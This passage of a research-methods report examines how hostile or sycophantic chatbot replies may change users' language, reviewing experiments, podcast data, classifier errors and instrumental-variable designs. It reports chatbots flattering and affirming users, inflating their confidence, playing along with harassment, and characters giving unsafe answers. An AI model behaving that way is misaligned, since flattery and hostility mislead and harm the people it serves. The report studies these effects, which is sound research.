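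Fresh and Shin describe conversations as jointly produced. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll both get the uncivil chatbot, so the hostility scores of their transcripts reflect the users as well as the chatbot. Comparing hostile with mild conversations inside the uncivil group therefore largely compares trolls with therapists, even though users were randomly assigned to that group.

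They distinguish several causal objects, meaning things whose effect a researcher might want to know. The table applies the main ones to hostile replies.

| Causal object | Question | How to estimate the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What happens if people get condition A instead of B? | Randomise the condition and compare averages |
| Opening message | What happens if the chatbot opens with an insult? | Randomise the opening and compare averages |
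| Policy | What happens if a different rule generates all the replies? | Randomise the rule and compare averages |
| Single later message | With the same conversation so far, what if the next reply is an insult? | Randomise that reply |
| Feature of the realised conversation | What does receiving hostility do, however it came about? | Use assignment as an instrument |

A chatbot's *policy* is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply, including any hidden instructions and the model's settings. The policy has to stay the same during the study. If the chatbot learns from earlier users, later users receive a different treatment with the same label.

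To study a single later message from the user, a program could choose at random between a curt reply and a warm one at the third turn. The user's earlier messages can't affect which reply the user gets, because the program chooses it at random after the user has written them. The result applies only to the points in conversations where the program intervened.

Only the last row calls for an instrument. Fresh and Shin write the local effect of a conversational feature as

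E[ Y(d) − Y(d′) | D(z) = d, D(z′) = d′ ]

Here z is the uncivil chatbot and z′ is the civil one. D(z) is the level of hostility that a person's conversation would reach with the uncivil chatbot, and Y(d) is that person's later language if the level is d. The formula gives the average effect of changing the level from d′ to d among people whose conversations would reach d′ with the civil chatbot and d with the uncivil one. If exposure is yes or no, these people are the compliers.

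A graded exposure makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose half of the people whose exposure changes receive one extra hostile reply and half receive four, and that the first extra reply raises hostile writing by 5 points while the rest do nothing. Exposure rises by an average of 2.5 replies and the outcome by 5 points. The ratio is therefore 2 points per reply, although no reply has that effect. Turning the score into a yes-or-no variable can violate the exclusion restriction. If the cut-off is 0.5, someone whose conversation score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 counts as having no change in exposure, so any effect of that rise on their language violates the restriction. Fresh and Shin also define the effect of one whole transcript compared with another, but a coin flip can't identify it because almost every transcript is unique.

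Their outcomes are attitudes or behaviour measured after the conversation ends. A user's next message is part of the conversation, so a researcher who uses it as the outcome has to count only the exposure that came before it. Otherwise, if exposure is "any hostile reply in this chat" and the outcome is "any hostile message in this chat", some of the replies counted as exposure will be responses to the messages counted as the outcome.

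Studies define sycophancy differently, so measuring exposure to it also requires choosing a definition. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four versions from earlier work: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they frame a situation. It studies active affirmation and compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking a side. Two of its experiments add a chatbot that challenges the user. The choice of comparison matters as much as the definition, because if affirmed users write with more certainty than challenged users, affirmation may have raised their certainty or the challenge may have lowered it.

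### How users shape what the chatbot writes

Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, looked for what led to toxic messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2023 collection of logs that Zeng and colleagues also used. They removed prompts that scripts had probably generated, then drew 500 conversations with at least one message that OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.25 or higher for toxicity. They found the most toxic message in each conversation and read backwards from it.

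They sorted the causes of toxic messages into five categories. A toxic message could be demanded, so that any other reply would have disobeyed the user; provoked, as when a user gave a chatbot playing a pirate permission to insult them; hinted at; an emotional reaction; or unprompted. Most of the toxicity came from users, who wrote toxic messages themselves and asked for or provoked toxic replies. The chatbots sometimes wrote toxic messages after only a hint, but very rarely without one.

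These results describe conversations that a classifier had already flagged, mostly with small, lightly moderated models. They show who set off the worst message, but not whether the chatbot's toxicity then changed how the user wrote. The emotional reactions suggest some influence on users, since in every such case the chatbot's answers upset the user, though usually because the chatbot had refused or answered poorly rather than because it was toxic.

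Users also influence a chatbot's style. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models take over one speaker's part in existing English dialogues from everyday conversation, films and radio interviews. They compared each generated line, and the human line it replaced, with the preceding line on length, function words (such as pronouns and articles), proper nouns and shared vocabulary. In 38 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the human had. The other speaker's lines were already written, so the model could not influence them, and the experiment can't show how a live user would respond.

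For live conversations, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed ChatGPT logs in eight languages with a measure that treats the two speakers separately:

score = P(reply contains a word, given that the previous message does) − P(reply contains the word)

For common nouns in English, ChatGPT's adaptation to its users scored 0.44, and users' adaptation to ChatGPT scored 0.14. Pairs of people in two older collections scored 0.10 to 0.13. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT adapts far too much, while users adapt to it about as much as they would to a person.

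Neither score measures a causal effect, because two speakers on the same topic use the same nouns even without influencing each other. The gap between the scores could also arise without influence if ChatGPT's replies are longer than users' messages. Suppose a tenth of conversations concern a certain topic, and a word appears only in those. In them, it appears in 90% of ChatGPT's long replies and 30% of users' short messages, whatever the other side wrote. ChatGPT then scores 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 and users score 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, which is about the same three-to-one ratio as in the logs. The replaced-dialogue experiment is better evidence that models copy people, because it compares the model with a human at the same point in the same conversation.

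Timing may help to separate users' adaptation to the model from the model's adaptation to users. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) found that, in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly at the first turn and then levelled off, while users gradually moved towards the model in their use of interpersonal pronouns. Blevins found no consistent trend over turns and suggests the difference may come from the measures. Chen and colleagues compared the similarity between speakers with the similarity in randomly paired conversations, whereas the score above captures only the response to the previous message.

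### Four measures of a user's language

Researchers could use any of the following as outcome language. These proposed definitions are exact enough for two teams to apply them the same way.

| Outcome | Definition | What an effect would say about lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the next message | Whether the user's first message after the exposure is toxic | Nothing; the reaction may end with the conversation |
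| Adoption of the chatbot's words | Of the words the chatbot introduced and the user had not used before, the share that the user writes within a fixed period | Little, unless it continues in later chats on other topics |
| Self-justifying or more certain wording | The share of a user's statements about a dispute that defend the user's own conduct, or the share of claims without a hedge such as "maybe" | Something, if the user writes the account days later and without the chatbot |
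| Language outside the chat | Any of these features in messages to other people over a fixed period | The most, especially if the period starts weeks after the exposure |

The next message is the easiest outcome to collect, but it is missing for users who leave after a hostile reply. Whether a user sent any toxic message in the following week has a value for every user, including those who leave.

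The definition of adoption leaves out words the user has already written. Chatbots repeat their users' vocabulary, so a user who writes "boundaries", reads it in the reply and writes it again would otherwise seem to have learned it from the chatbot. Even a word the user hasn't written before may come from the topic rather than the chatbot. A researcher should therefore check whether users whom the instrument assigned to the other chatbot also use the same words.

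Self-justifying wording differs from what people report about themselves. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had received sycophantic answers rated themselves less willing to repair a conflict, but someone who gives a low rating may still write a conciliatory message. Within the chat, users could even justify themselves less when they are more convinced they are right. A user whom the chatbot has just told they are right has no need to argue, while a user it has challenged will probably write several sentences of self-defence. It would be safer to ask everybody to write the same thing after the chat, such as a message to the other person in the dispute.

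Counting hedges can also be an unreliable way to measure uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues searched chatbots' replies for phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps", but only 18% of the 60 matches they checked expressed the chatbot's own uncertainty. Most of the others came from fiction and role-play.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) shows one way to measure language outside the chat. It followed people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit and measured both the average toxicity of their comments and the proportion that were toxic. These measures can diverge because a person may post fewer toxic comments but worse ones. Hostility in the chatbot conversation had no statistically significant relation to the later change in the proportion of toxic comments, so researchers can't assume that it predicts behaviour elsewhere.

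### Messages that are hard to classify

Zeng and colleagues wanted to count hostility towards the chatbot, so their rule was to count a message only if the user addressed hostile speech to the chatbot in his or her own voice. An AI judge applied this rule to samples of messages that their word lists had flagged, and accepted 30% of the flagged insults and 11.5% of the flagged profanity. A study of whether hostile replies make people more abusive in general should also count an insult about a neighbour.

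When a user quotes the chatbot, as in "Did you just call me an idiot?", the message contains an insult that the user did not make. The published word list would still flag it as an insult, as it would any message containing "idiot". Quotations should not count as toxicity or adoption, because the user is mentioning the chatbot's words rather than using them.

In role-play, a user may write a villain's threats. The user chose to write this toxic text, but it is weak evidence of how they speak outside the story. A study could count such messages separately and check whether toxic language carries over into the same user's ordinary messages.

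An insult aimed at the chatbot is the user's own language, but it may be retaliation that the user would never direct at a person. It belongs in the next-message outcome, with its target recorded. Moderation labels do not identify the target. Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that OpenAI's tool flagged for harassment or hate but the word lists missed. Only 8% were directed at the chatbot, and most of the rest were requests for toxic material.

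Pasted text causes similar errors. In Schneider and colleagues' sample, one user asked the chatbot to rate a list of abusive messages, and the moderation tool scored the request as toxic. The researchers estimate that well under 5% of conversations include prompts with a lot of outside text. Even this small share could matter, because the moderation tool flagged harassment or hate in only 1.1% of user messages in the same logs. Zeng and colleagues reduced the problem by counting most matches in messages longer than 800 characters only if they fell in the first 400 or last 200 characters. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual coercion.

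When language is measured outside the chat, messages drafted by the chatbot are the most misleading case. If a user asks for a letter to a landlord and sends it unchanged, every measure of adoption will be high, though the user may write exactly as before. The chatbot has changed the language the landlord receives, but this is an effect on what the user sends, not on how the user writes. The chatbot's company could find such messages by comparing them with its logs. An outside researcher could ask people to write something without assistance.

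### Errors that depend on the chatbot's message

No classifier will get all these cases right, and the resulting bias depends on whether its errors are related to the exposure. The arithmetic for misrecorded exposure also applies to the outcome. Here, sensitivity is the share of toxic messages that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless messages that it does not flag. If both are the same for everyone, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Such errors therefore shrink the estimate, whereas missed exposures inflated it in Modern Warfare III. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on real prompts to a chatbot and found that OpenAI's moderation tool of the time caught only 11.7% of the toxic ones. With that tool, a true effect of 5 percentage points would appear as about 0.6 points.

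Errors that vary with the exposure can create an effect out of nothing. Suppose an AI judge receives each user message together with the chatbot message before it. It wrongly labels a harmless reply, such as "Fine, carry on", as toxic 3% of the time after a hostile message and 1% of the time after any other. Assume that no user writes anything toxic, and that a fair coin again gives 30% of chatbot A's users and 10% of B's a hostile reply. The recorded rates are

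A: 0.30 × 3% + 0.70 × 1% = 1.6%

B: 0.10 × 3% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.2%

Dividing the difference of 0.4 points by 0.20 gives an effect of 2 points, which equals the difference between the judge's two error rates. A larger sample would only make this false result look more certain. The coin is random, but it affects the recorded outcome through the judge as well as through the user, so the exclusion restriction fails.

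A judge of the user's language could easily come to rely on the chatbot's replies. Lin and colleagues trained one classifier on users' prompts and another on the chatbot's replies alone to predict whether people had labelled the prompt toxic. The first scored 72.1 and the second 63.3 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is perfect. Giving a classifier both texts raised the score only to 72.6. These average scores do not show whether mistakes are more common after hostile replies.

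Hiding the chatbot's message from the judge removes this route but leaves others. A user can quote a chatbot's insult only after receiving one, so a judge that mistakes quotations for insults will make more errors among exposed users. Some messages also make no sense without their context. The moderation tool gave a high toxicity score to the question "how can I remove these children?" Schneider and colleagues found this question in a conversation about JavaScript, where "children" are parts of a web page. The tool would also miss a request for further abuse if the user wrote only "tell me more".

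A researcher can measure how much the judge's labels depend on context by showing it the same user messages twice, once after a hostile chatbot message and once after a neutral one. Any difference in the labels then comes from the context. Part of that difference may be legitimate, because the same sentence can be sincere in one conversation and sarcastic in another. People who don't know which chatbot a user was assigned should therefore also label a random sample of messages from each group, including some that the classifier passed as harmless. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 messages that neither of their detectors had flagged and found that four should have been flagged.

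## What randomised experiments show about chatbots and users' language

In several experiments, researchers have randomised what a chatbot writes and then examined how people speak or write. When everyone receives the output assigned to their group, the difference between the groups estimates the effect of exposure without an instrument. The results also suggest how large an effect an instrumental-variable study could find. They range from a large effect on the choice between two synonyms to no detectable effect on toxic comments.

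### Borrowed words

The largest effect comes from *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player picked the matching picture and then described it aloud. Hidden instructions made the chatbot use one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup".

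After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. The chatbot used each word with some players and its synonym with others, so an existing preference for "mug" can't explain the gap. Hearing a word from the chatbot made people about 35 percentage points more likely to use it. The gap during the game was 44 points (61% against 17%), so about four-fifths of it remained after the break. When players later saw both words and had to pick one, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time and the other 37%, a gap of 26 points. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

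The game was well suited to producing such an effect. The chatbot used each word in four rounds, and players also practised many of the words by describing the same pictures themselves. The new pictures showed the same kinds of objects and actions, and players described them for a future player of the same game. Yakura and colleagues regard the result as an early signal because the experiment lasted only one session.

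The effect looks much smaller in ordinary talk. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which was randomly instructed either to be warm or to adhere formally to company guidelines. Afterwards, each person discussed the task face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. An average utterance contained 3.00 words from the person's own ChatGPT session, compared with 2.79 from the session of a randomly chosen person in the other group (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one word in every five utterances.

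Even this may be too high. Participants could type anything to ChatGPT, and its answers depended partly on what they typed. A person's own session would therefore tend to share more vocabulary with that person than a stranger's session would, even if ChatGPT had no influence on anyone. Riedl and colleagues could remove this problem by comparing each person's speech only with strangers' sessions, and testing whether it overlaps more with sessions from the person's own group than with sessions from the other group.

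### The rise and fall of "delve"

Yakura and colleagues also looked for ChatGPT's vocabulary in podcasts, using 824,634 episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted conversation, the latest from April 2026. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused the word "delve". To estimate how often podcasters would have said it without ChatGPT, the researchers built a *synthetic control*. This is a weighted average of other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and whose use had followed the same trend as "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its control.

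| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise in "delve" in science and technology podcasts has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Outside the three categories where people probably encountered ChatGPT's prose most often, "delve" rose little or not at all, and in sports podcasts it was slightly below its control. Other words followed a similar pattern in science and technology podcasts, where 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT most overused became more common than predicted from their controls and eight became less common. Some of these words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed more common.

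The later fall has at least two possible causes. One is that newer models use the word less. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. With GPT-4o they rose 40-fold, and with GPT-5 they fell slightly below the human level. The other is that people had learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If speakers had only been hearing the word less often, its use should have drifted back towards the control. Instead it fell well below the control, which suggests that some speakers now avoid the word, although a control fitted to the years before 2022 may be less reliable by 2026. The effect of a chatbot's language can therefore change direction within two years, and an estimate from one period may not hold in another.

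The podcast analysis estimates the effect of ChatGPT's release on a population in which people also copy one another's language. It is not a randomised experiment, and its data don't show which speakers used ChatGPT. Some may have picked up "delve" from colleagues or from articles that ChatGPT had helped to write. The effect on the population could be larger or smaller than the effect on a single user of reading the chatbot's answers.

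### A chatbot's general style

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader influence than one on the choice between "mug" and "cup". They gave 312 people up to eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with the help of a chatbot that was either friendly and encouraging or brief and direct. Those with the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the conversation, and 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of the others.

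The friendly chatbot wrote longer and more positive messages, but its users did not write significantly longer ones, and there was no clear sign that they adopted its positive vocabulary or moved closer to its style. With about 155 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly a third of a standard deviation or more, so it doesn't rule out a small effect.

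Derner and colleagues found that the chatbot's and the user's language were correlated in 15 of 37 word categories, including numbers, personal pronouns and words about work, which they interpret as selective alignment. But these correlations do not come from the random assignment, so a shared topic could produce them without either side influencing the other, as it could in the ChatGPT logs that Blevins analysed.

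The picture game gave people more reason to reuse the chatbot's words than the map task did. Players had to name things the chatbot had just named. They had two equally good words for each, and had recently heard one of them several times. The researchers counted only those words. In the map task, the chatbot gave directions and the user asked for them. Someone typing "left or right at the lake?" has little use for the chatbot's encouraging phrases. Here the researchers measured the style of whole messages. The results are compatible if people readily reuse a word when they need one but do not change how they write in general after a few minutes of a particular tone.

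Any effect of hostile chatbot output on users' language may also depend on the situation. A user who picks up an insult from a chatbot needs someone to direct it at, so a study that measured only requests for recipes could miss an effect that would appear in an argument.

### Flattery and what people write afterwards

The main experiments on sycophancy measured judgements and intentions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* originally reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

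In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own past over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the difference between the approving and disapproving conditions on scales from 1 to 7.

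| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The *Science* version also includes an exploratory analysis of participants' own wording. In the imagined disputes, people wrote a message to the other person before giving their ratings. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a disapproving chatbot reply and in 50% after an approving one. This is the most direct randomised evidence in these studies that sycophancy changes what people write. Everybody wrote the same kind of message, so the gap can't be due to one group having more to argue about with the chatbot.

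It is less clear that flattery caused the gap. Half the participants read a reply that told them they were wrong and explained why, which may have prompted an apology and supplied some of its content. The researchers report that they did not include a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" answers as approval. The 25-point gap could therefore reflect flattery discouraging apologies, criticism encouraging them, or both. The participants were also writing as somebody else, immediately after reading the reply.

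*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* suggests that criticism may account for a good part of it. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. In the article's three-week trial, people felt more certain of their views after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to one that challenged them, but not significantly more than after talking to a neutral one. These outcomes differ from writing an apology, and a neutral answer may itself be mildly affirming.

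The trial is also the best evidence on repeated exposure to a sycophantic chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers found no significant difference in time spent with other people or in intellectual humility. These outcomes all come from questionnaires, but the article's five main experiments also produced 12,766 conversations. The researchers could use the transcripts to test whether users' wording changed from one session to the next.

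Those experiments used chatbots with special instructions, but an ordinary chatbot can also mislead people by going along with them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. People typed a guess, and the chatbot showed them more examples. When the examples were unrelated to the guess, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using an unmodified GPT-5.1. The unmodified model also inflated people's confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths checked whether the guesses were correct and had people rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but they did not assess how people worded their guesses. It remains to be tested whether overconfident users also write with fewer hedges.

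### Toxic language

The experiments on toxicity are less direct. One removed other people's toxic posts, and another put toxic commenters in conversation with a polite chatbot.

In the first, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 social media users and recorded what they saw and wrote for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, their browser extension then hid posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.3 for six weeks, without telling the users when the hiding began. It hid about 7% of what the sites would have shown them, which lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The extension never hid what users wrote themselves, yet the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

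Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues interpret this as evidence that toxicity is contagious. A simpler possibility is that the extension removed provocations without changing how people write when provoked, since people can't write an angry reply to a post they never see. Comparing replies with posts that start a new discussion would help distinguish these explanations, because a fall in both would be harder to explain by missing provocations. The same ambiguity would arise if a company removed hostile chatbot replies and found that users swore at the chatbot less.

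Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kalra (2024) on a TikTok-like platform in India as evidence that recommendation algorithms increase users' engagement and their exposure to uncivil content. For this report, the experiment is mainly evidence about exposure. An algorithm also changes which topics and people users see, so if their language changes after the algorithm does, the change could have many causes besides toxicity.

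The second experiment tested whether a civil chatbot could make people who post toxic comments more civil. *Taming Toxic Talk* reports a trial in seven Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. The researchers invited people who had posted comments that moderators removed and an automatic classifier scored as toxic. About 12% agreed, and the researchers randomly assigned these 893 people to one of several chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation. The first chatbots asked about the removed comment, and some told stories or appealed to the community's rules. Later ones asked more generally about behaviour online.

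Over the four weeks after the removed comment, *Taming Toxic Talk* found no statistically significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control groups in the toxicity of their comments, the share that were toxic, or the chance that moderators removed another one. Combining all the chatbots into a single group did not change this result. The conversations themselves often seemed promising, though. In the later version, 34% of participants reflected on their behaviour and 11% were hostile, compared with 12% and 29% in the earlier version.

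Several features of the trial could have hidden an effect. The median conversation had three messages from each side and lasted 21 minutes, a very small dose compared with six weeks of altered social media. Some people never answered the chatbot's first question but were still counted in its group. Participants who had been more toxic before the trial were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the chatbots may have had their best conversations with people who had little to change. Still, the trial shows that people can express regret to a chatbot without any detectable change in what they write elsewhere.

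These results suggest planning for a small effect of hostile chatbot output. Suppose 4% of users write a hostile message in a given week, and receiving a hostile reply raises the share by a quarter, to 5%. That increase is similar to the change in the browser experiment, so it is probably high for a single reply. If random assignment to one of two chatbots changes exposure by 20 percentage points, the difference in users' language will be 0.2 points. A study needs about 150,000 users per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If assignment changes exposure by only 3 points, the difference shrinks to 0.03 points and the study needs about 6.7 million users per chatbot.

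### What experimenters have not assigned

The chatbot experiments exposed volunteers to mild content for a short time. The approving replies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* concerned everyday disputes, whereas the article also cites cases that link sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide. Even in the three-week trial, participants talked to the chatbot only every other day and it kept no memory between conversations, which is a very different exposure from talking every night for a year to a companion chatbot that keeps a memory of the user.

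Random assignment also separates what people receive from what they want. This removes confounding, but in ordinary use many people who receive harmful output have asked for it. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Flattery may affect people who choose it more than others because they trust it, or less because they are used to it. Researchers could test this by recording people's preferences before assigning chatbots at random, then estimating the effect separately for those who wanted flattery and those who did not.

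Researchers could not randomly expose people to severe abuse or encouragement of self-harm, but ethical rules allow some exposure to unpleasant content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment in which some of the 4,120 participants saw a hateful or profane post. For the live chats about real conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers chose relatively low-stakes disputes to limit distress, obtained approval from Stanford's ethics board, and told participants afterwards that the chatbot's stance had been part of the experiment. These precautions are adequate when the likely harm is small and an explanation can largely undo it.

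Debriefing, advance warnings and excluding vulnerable people stop being adequate safeguards as exposure becomes more severe or lasts longer. An explanation at the end can't undo months of abuse or a ruined friendship. Warning people that a chatbot will insult them makes the insults part of a game, but concealing it means deceiving them about a risk. Excluding vulnerable people protects them but leaves out those for whom the effect may be largest. Stronger evidence of harm also makes it harder to justify exposing anyone to measure the harm more precisely.

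Removing harmful output from a random group is easier to defend, because nobody has to receive more of it than they otherwise would. The browser experiment came close to this, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had the extension automatically open Twitter's "Show more replies" sections for both groups, and the site places more of the toxic replies there. A chatbot company could run such a trial, but outside researchers usually can't change what its chatbot writes. The company would also have to justify leaving the output in place for the control group once it knew how to remove it.

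Researchers can use instrumental variables to study exposure that would be unethical to assign. People already receive hostile and flattering answers from chatbots, so a researcher with a valid instrument can estimate how those answers affect users' language without exposing anyone to additional harm.

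## When users choose the chatbot: a character's record with other users as the instrument

The Call of Duty instrument usually fails when applied to chatbots, because users choose which chatbot they talk to. In the chatbot version, a researcher could calculate how often a chatbot used toxic language with everyone except the user under study, and use this leave-one-out record as the instrument for that user's exposure. The calculation needs only ordinary logs.

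### The two equations

Take one user and one chatbot in a single conversation. Y is 1 if the user writes toxic language and 0 otherwise, and D is the same for the chatbot. As in Warzone, each side affects the other:

Y = α + βD + ε

D = κ + θY + η

Here α is the user's usual tendency to write toxic language, and κ is the chatbot's. The terms ε and η stand for everything else that affects each side. In the game both sides were players, so β appeared in both equations. A user's effect on a chatbot, θ, is probably much larger than β, since chatbots copy their users' language and often do what users ask.

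Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for D gives

D = [κ + η + θ(α + ε)] / (1 − βθ)

A valid instrument changes κ but is unrelated to α and ε. The record, R, is the average of D over the chatbot's other users. If there are many of them, the chance variation in η averages out, and

R = [κ + θ × (average of α + ε among the other users)] / (1 − βθ)

The record therefore combines the chatbot's own tendency with the tendencies of the people who use it.

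### Why one model is not enough

If everyone talks to the same model with the same settings, κ is the same for all of them and the record barely varies. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users receive a toxic reply. The record is 999/9,999 for each exposed user and 1,000/9,999 for everyone else, and it differs only because each user is left out of their own record. Because the record is an exact linear function of the user's own exposure, the instrumental estimate equals the ordinary regression coefficient and is confounded in the same way.

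The variation must come from different models, versions or characters. New versions tend to reach everyone at about the same time, so comparing versions means comparing time periods. Zeng and colleagues found that different models attract different people. A *character* is a persona users can select, such as a companion or a role-play figure, and a single platform may offer millions of them.

Characters differ in what they write. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) tested 200 characters on each of 16 platforms, asking each character 50 questions from a safety test. On every platform, the characters' scores varied by more than chance. Characters with a cruel personality gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, and humble ones about 10 points less often. The test covers many kinds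 of unsafe content, from insults to fraud, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much exposure to toxic language would vary.

### Users who know what they are choosing

On Character.AI, one of the largest of these platforms, users can often tell in advance that a character will be hostile. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) avoided characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully" because they could inflate the measured rates of harm. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, read the descriptions of 1,468 of the platform's most popular characters and 1,000 randomly chosen ones. Violence or abuse appeared in 22% of the popular characters' descriptions and 12% of the randomly chosen ones. One character's creator described it as "Flirty, violent, murderous, has a crush on you".

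An invented example shows how much this can distort the estimate. A hostile and a mild character each have 10,000 users, who this time chose their character. As before, the true effect of a hostile reply is 5 percentage points, and 30% of the hostile character's users and 10% of the mild character's users receive one.

| | Hostile character | Mild character |
|---|---|---|
| Would write hostile messages without any exposure | 6.0% | 2.0% |
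| Receive a hostile reply | 30% | 10% |
| Added by exposure | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Write hostile messages | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The ratio is

(0.075 − 0.025) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

or 25 points, five times the truth. The groups' baseline rates differ by 4 points, and dividing by 0.20 turns that into an error of 20 points. If hostile replies had no effect on anyone, the estimate would still be 20 points. The usual statistics would give no warning, since the first-stage F statistic would be about 1,300 and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 22 to 28 points.

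The instrument can even give a worse estimate than the raw comparison. Suppose that among the users of each character, receiving a hostile reply is unrelated to how hostile a person was beforehand. Then 10% of all exposed users and 3.75% of all unexposed users write hostile messages, so the raw comparison gives 6.25 points, much closer to the true effect of 5 than the instrument's estimate is. The raw comparison draws partly on differences between users of the same character, which add no bias in this example. The instrument uses only differences between characters, and users' choices of character bias those.

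### The clientele problem

Even if users paid no attention to how hostile a character is, its record would partly reflect the kind of users it attracts. Schneider and colleagues found that toxic chatbot messages mostly follow prompts that demand or provoke them. A character can therefore acquire a toxic record by attracting people who ask for toxicity.

Users also shape characters more directly. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analyses posts in which Character.AI users describe giving a character examples of dialogue to imitate and editing its replies until they get what they want. If the logs contain only the edited replies, users wrote some of the text counted as the character's "toxic output".

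The two equations show what this does to the estimate. Suppose the characters' own tendencies are unrelated to those of their users, but some characters happen to have ruder users than others. Let w be the share of the variation in records that comes from κ, with the rest coming from the clientele. With many users per character,

estimate = w × β + (1 − w) × 1/θ

The estimate equals the true effect, β, if all the variation comes from the characters, but equals 1/θ if it all comes from the clientele. That second value depends on how users affect chatbots, not on how chatbots affect users. Chu and colleagues found that companion chatbots played along with about 45% of harassing messages, so we can set θ to 0.5, which makes 1/θ equal to 2, or 200 percentage points. If β is 5 points and only 5% of the variation comes from the clientele, the estimate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 14.75 points, almost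 three times the true effect.

These equations describe language within one conversation. If the outcome is what users write in the following week, that writing can't affect the chatbot's earlier replies, but the clientele problem remains because the same tastes shape both the users' prompts and their later writing.

A character's users may also influence one another outside the chat. Character.AI's official Discord server has more than 500,000 members, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the service, and members can pick up each other's jokes and insults there. Events can also affect many users of the same character at once. Kieserman and colleagues quote a user who complained that the chatbot platform's filters had begun to block cuddling and kissing. A change like that could anger users of romantic characters in the same week,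 and the anger would show up in both a character's record and the language of the user under study.

Morrier and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for Warzone. For their instrument, it is enough that the other influences on a player's speech in a match with a teammate are independent of the other influences on that teammate's speech in matches with others. For characters, these other influences include the prompts and moods of other users, who may belong to the same community.

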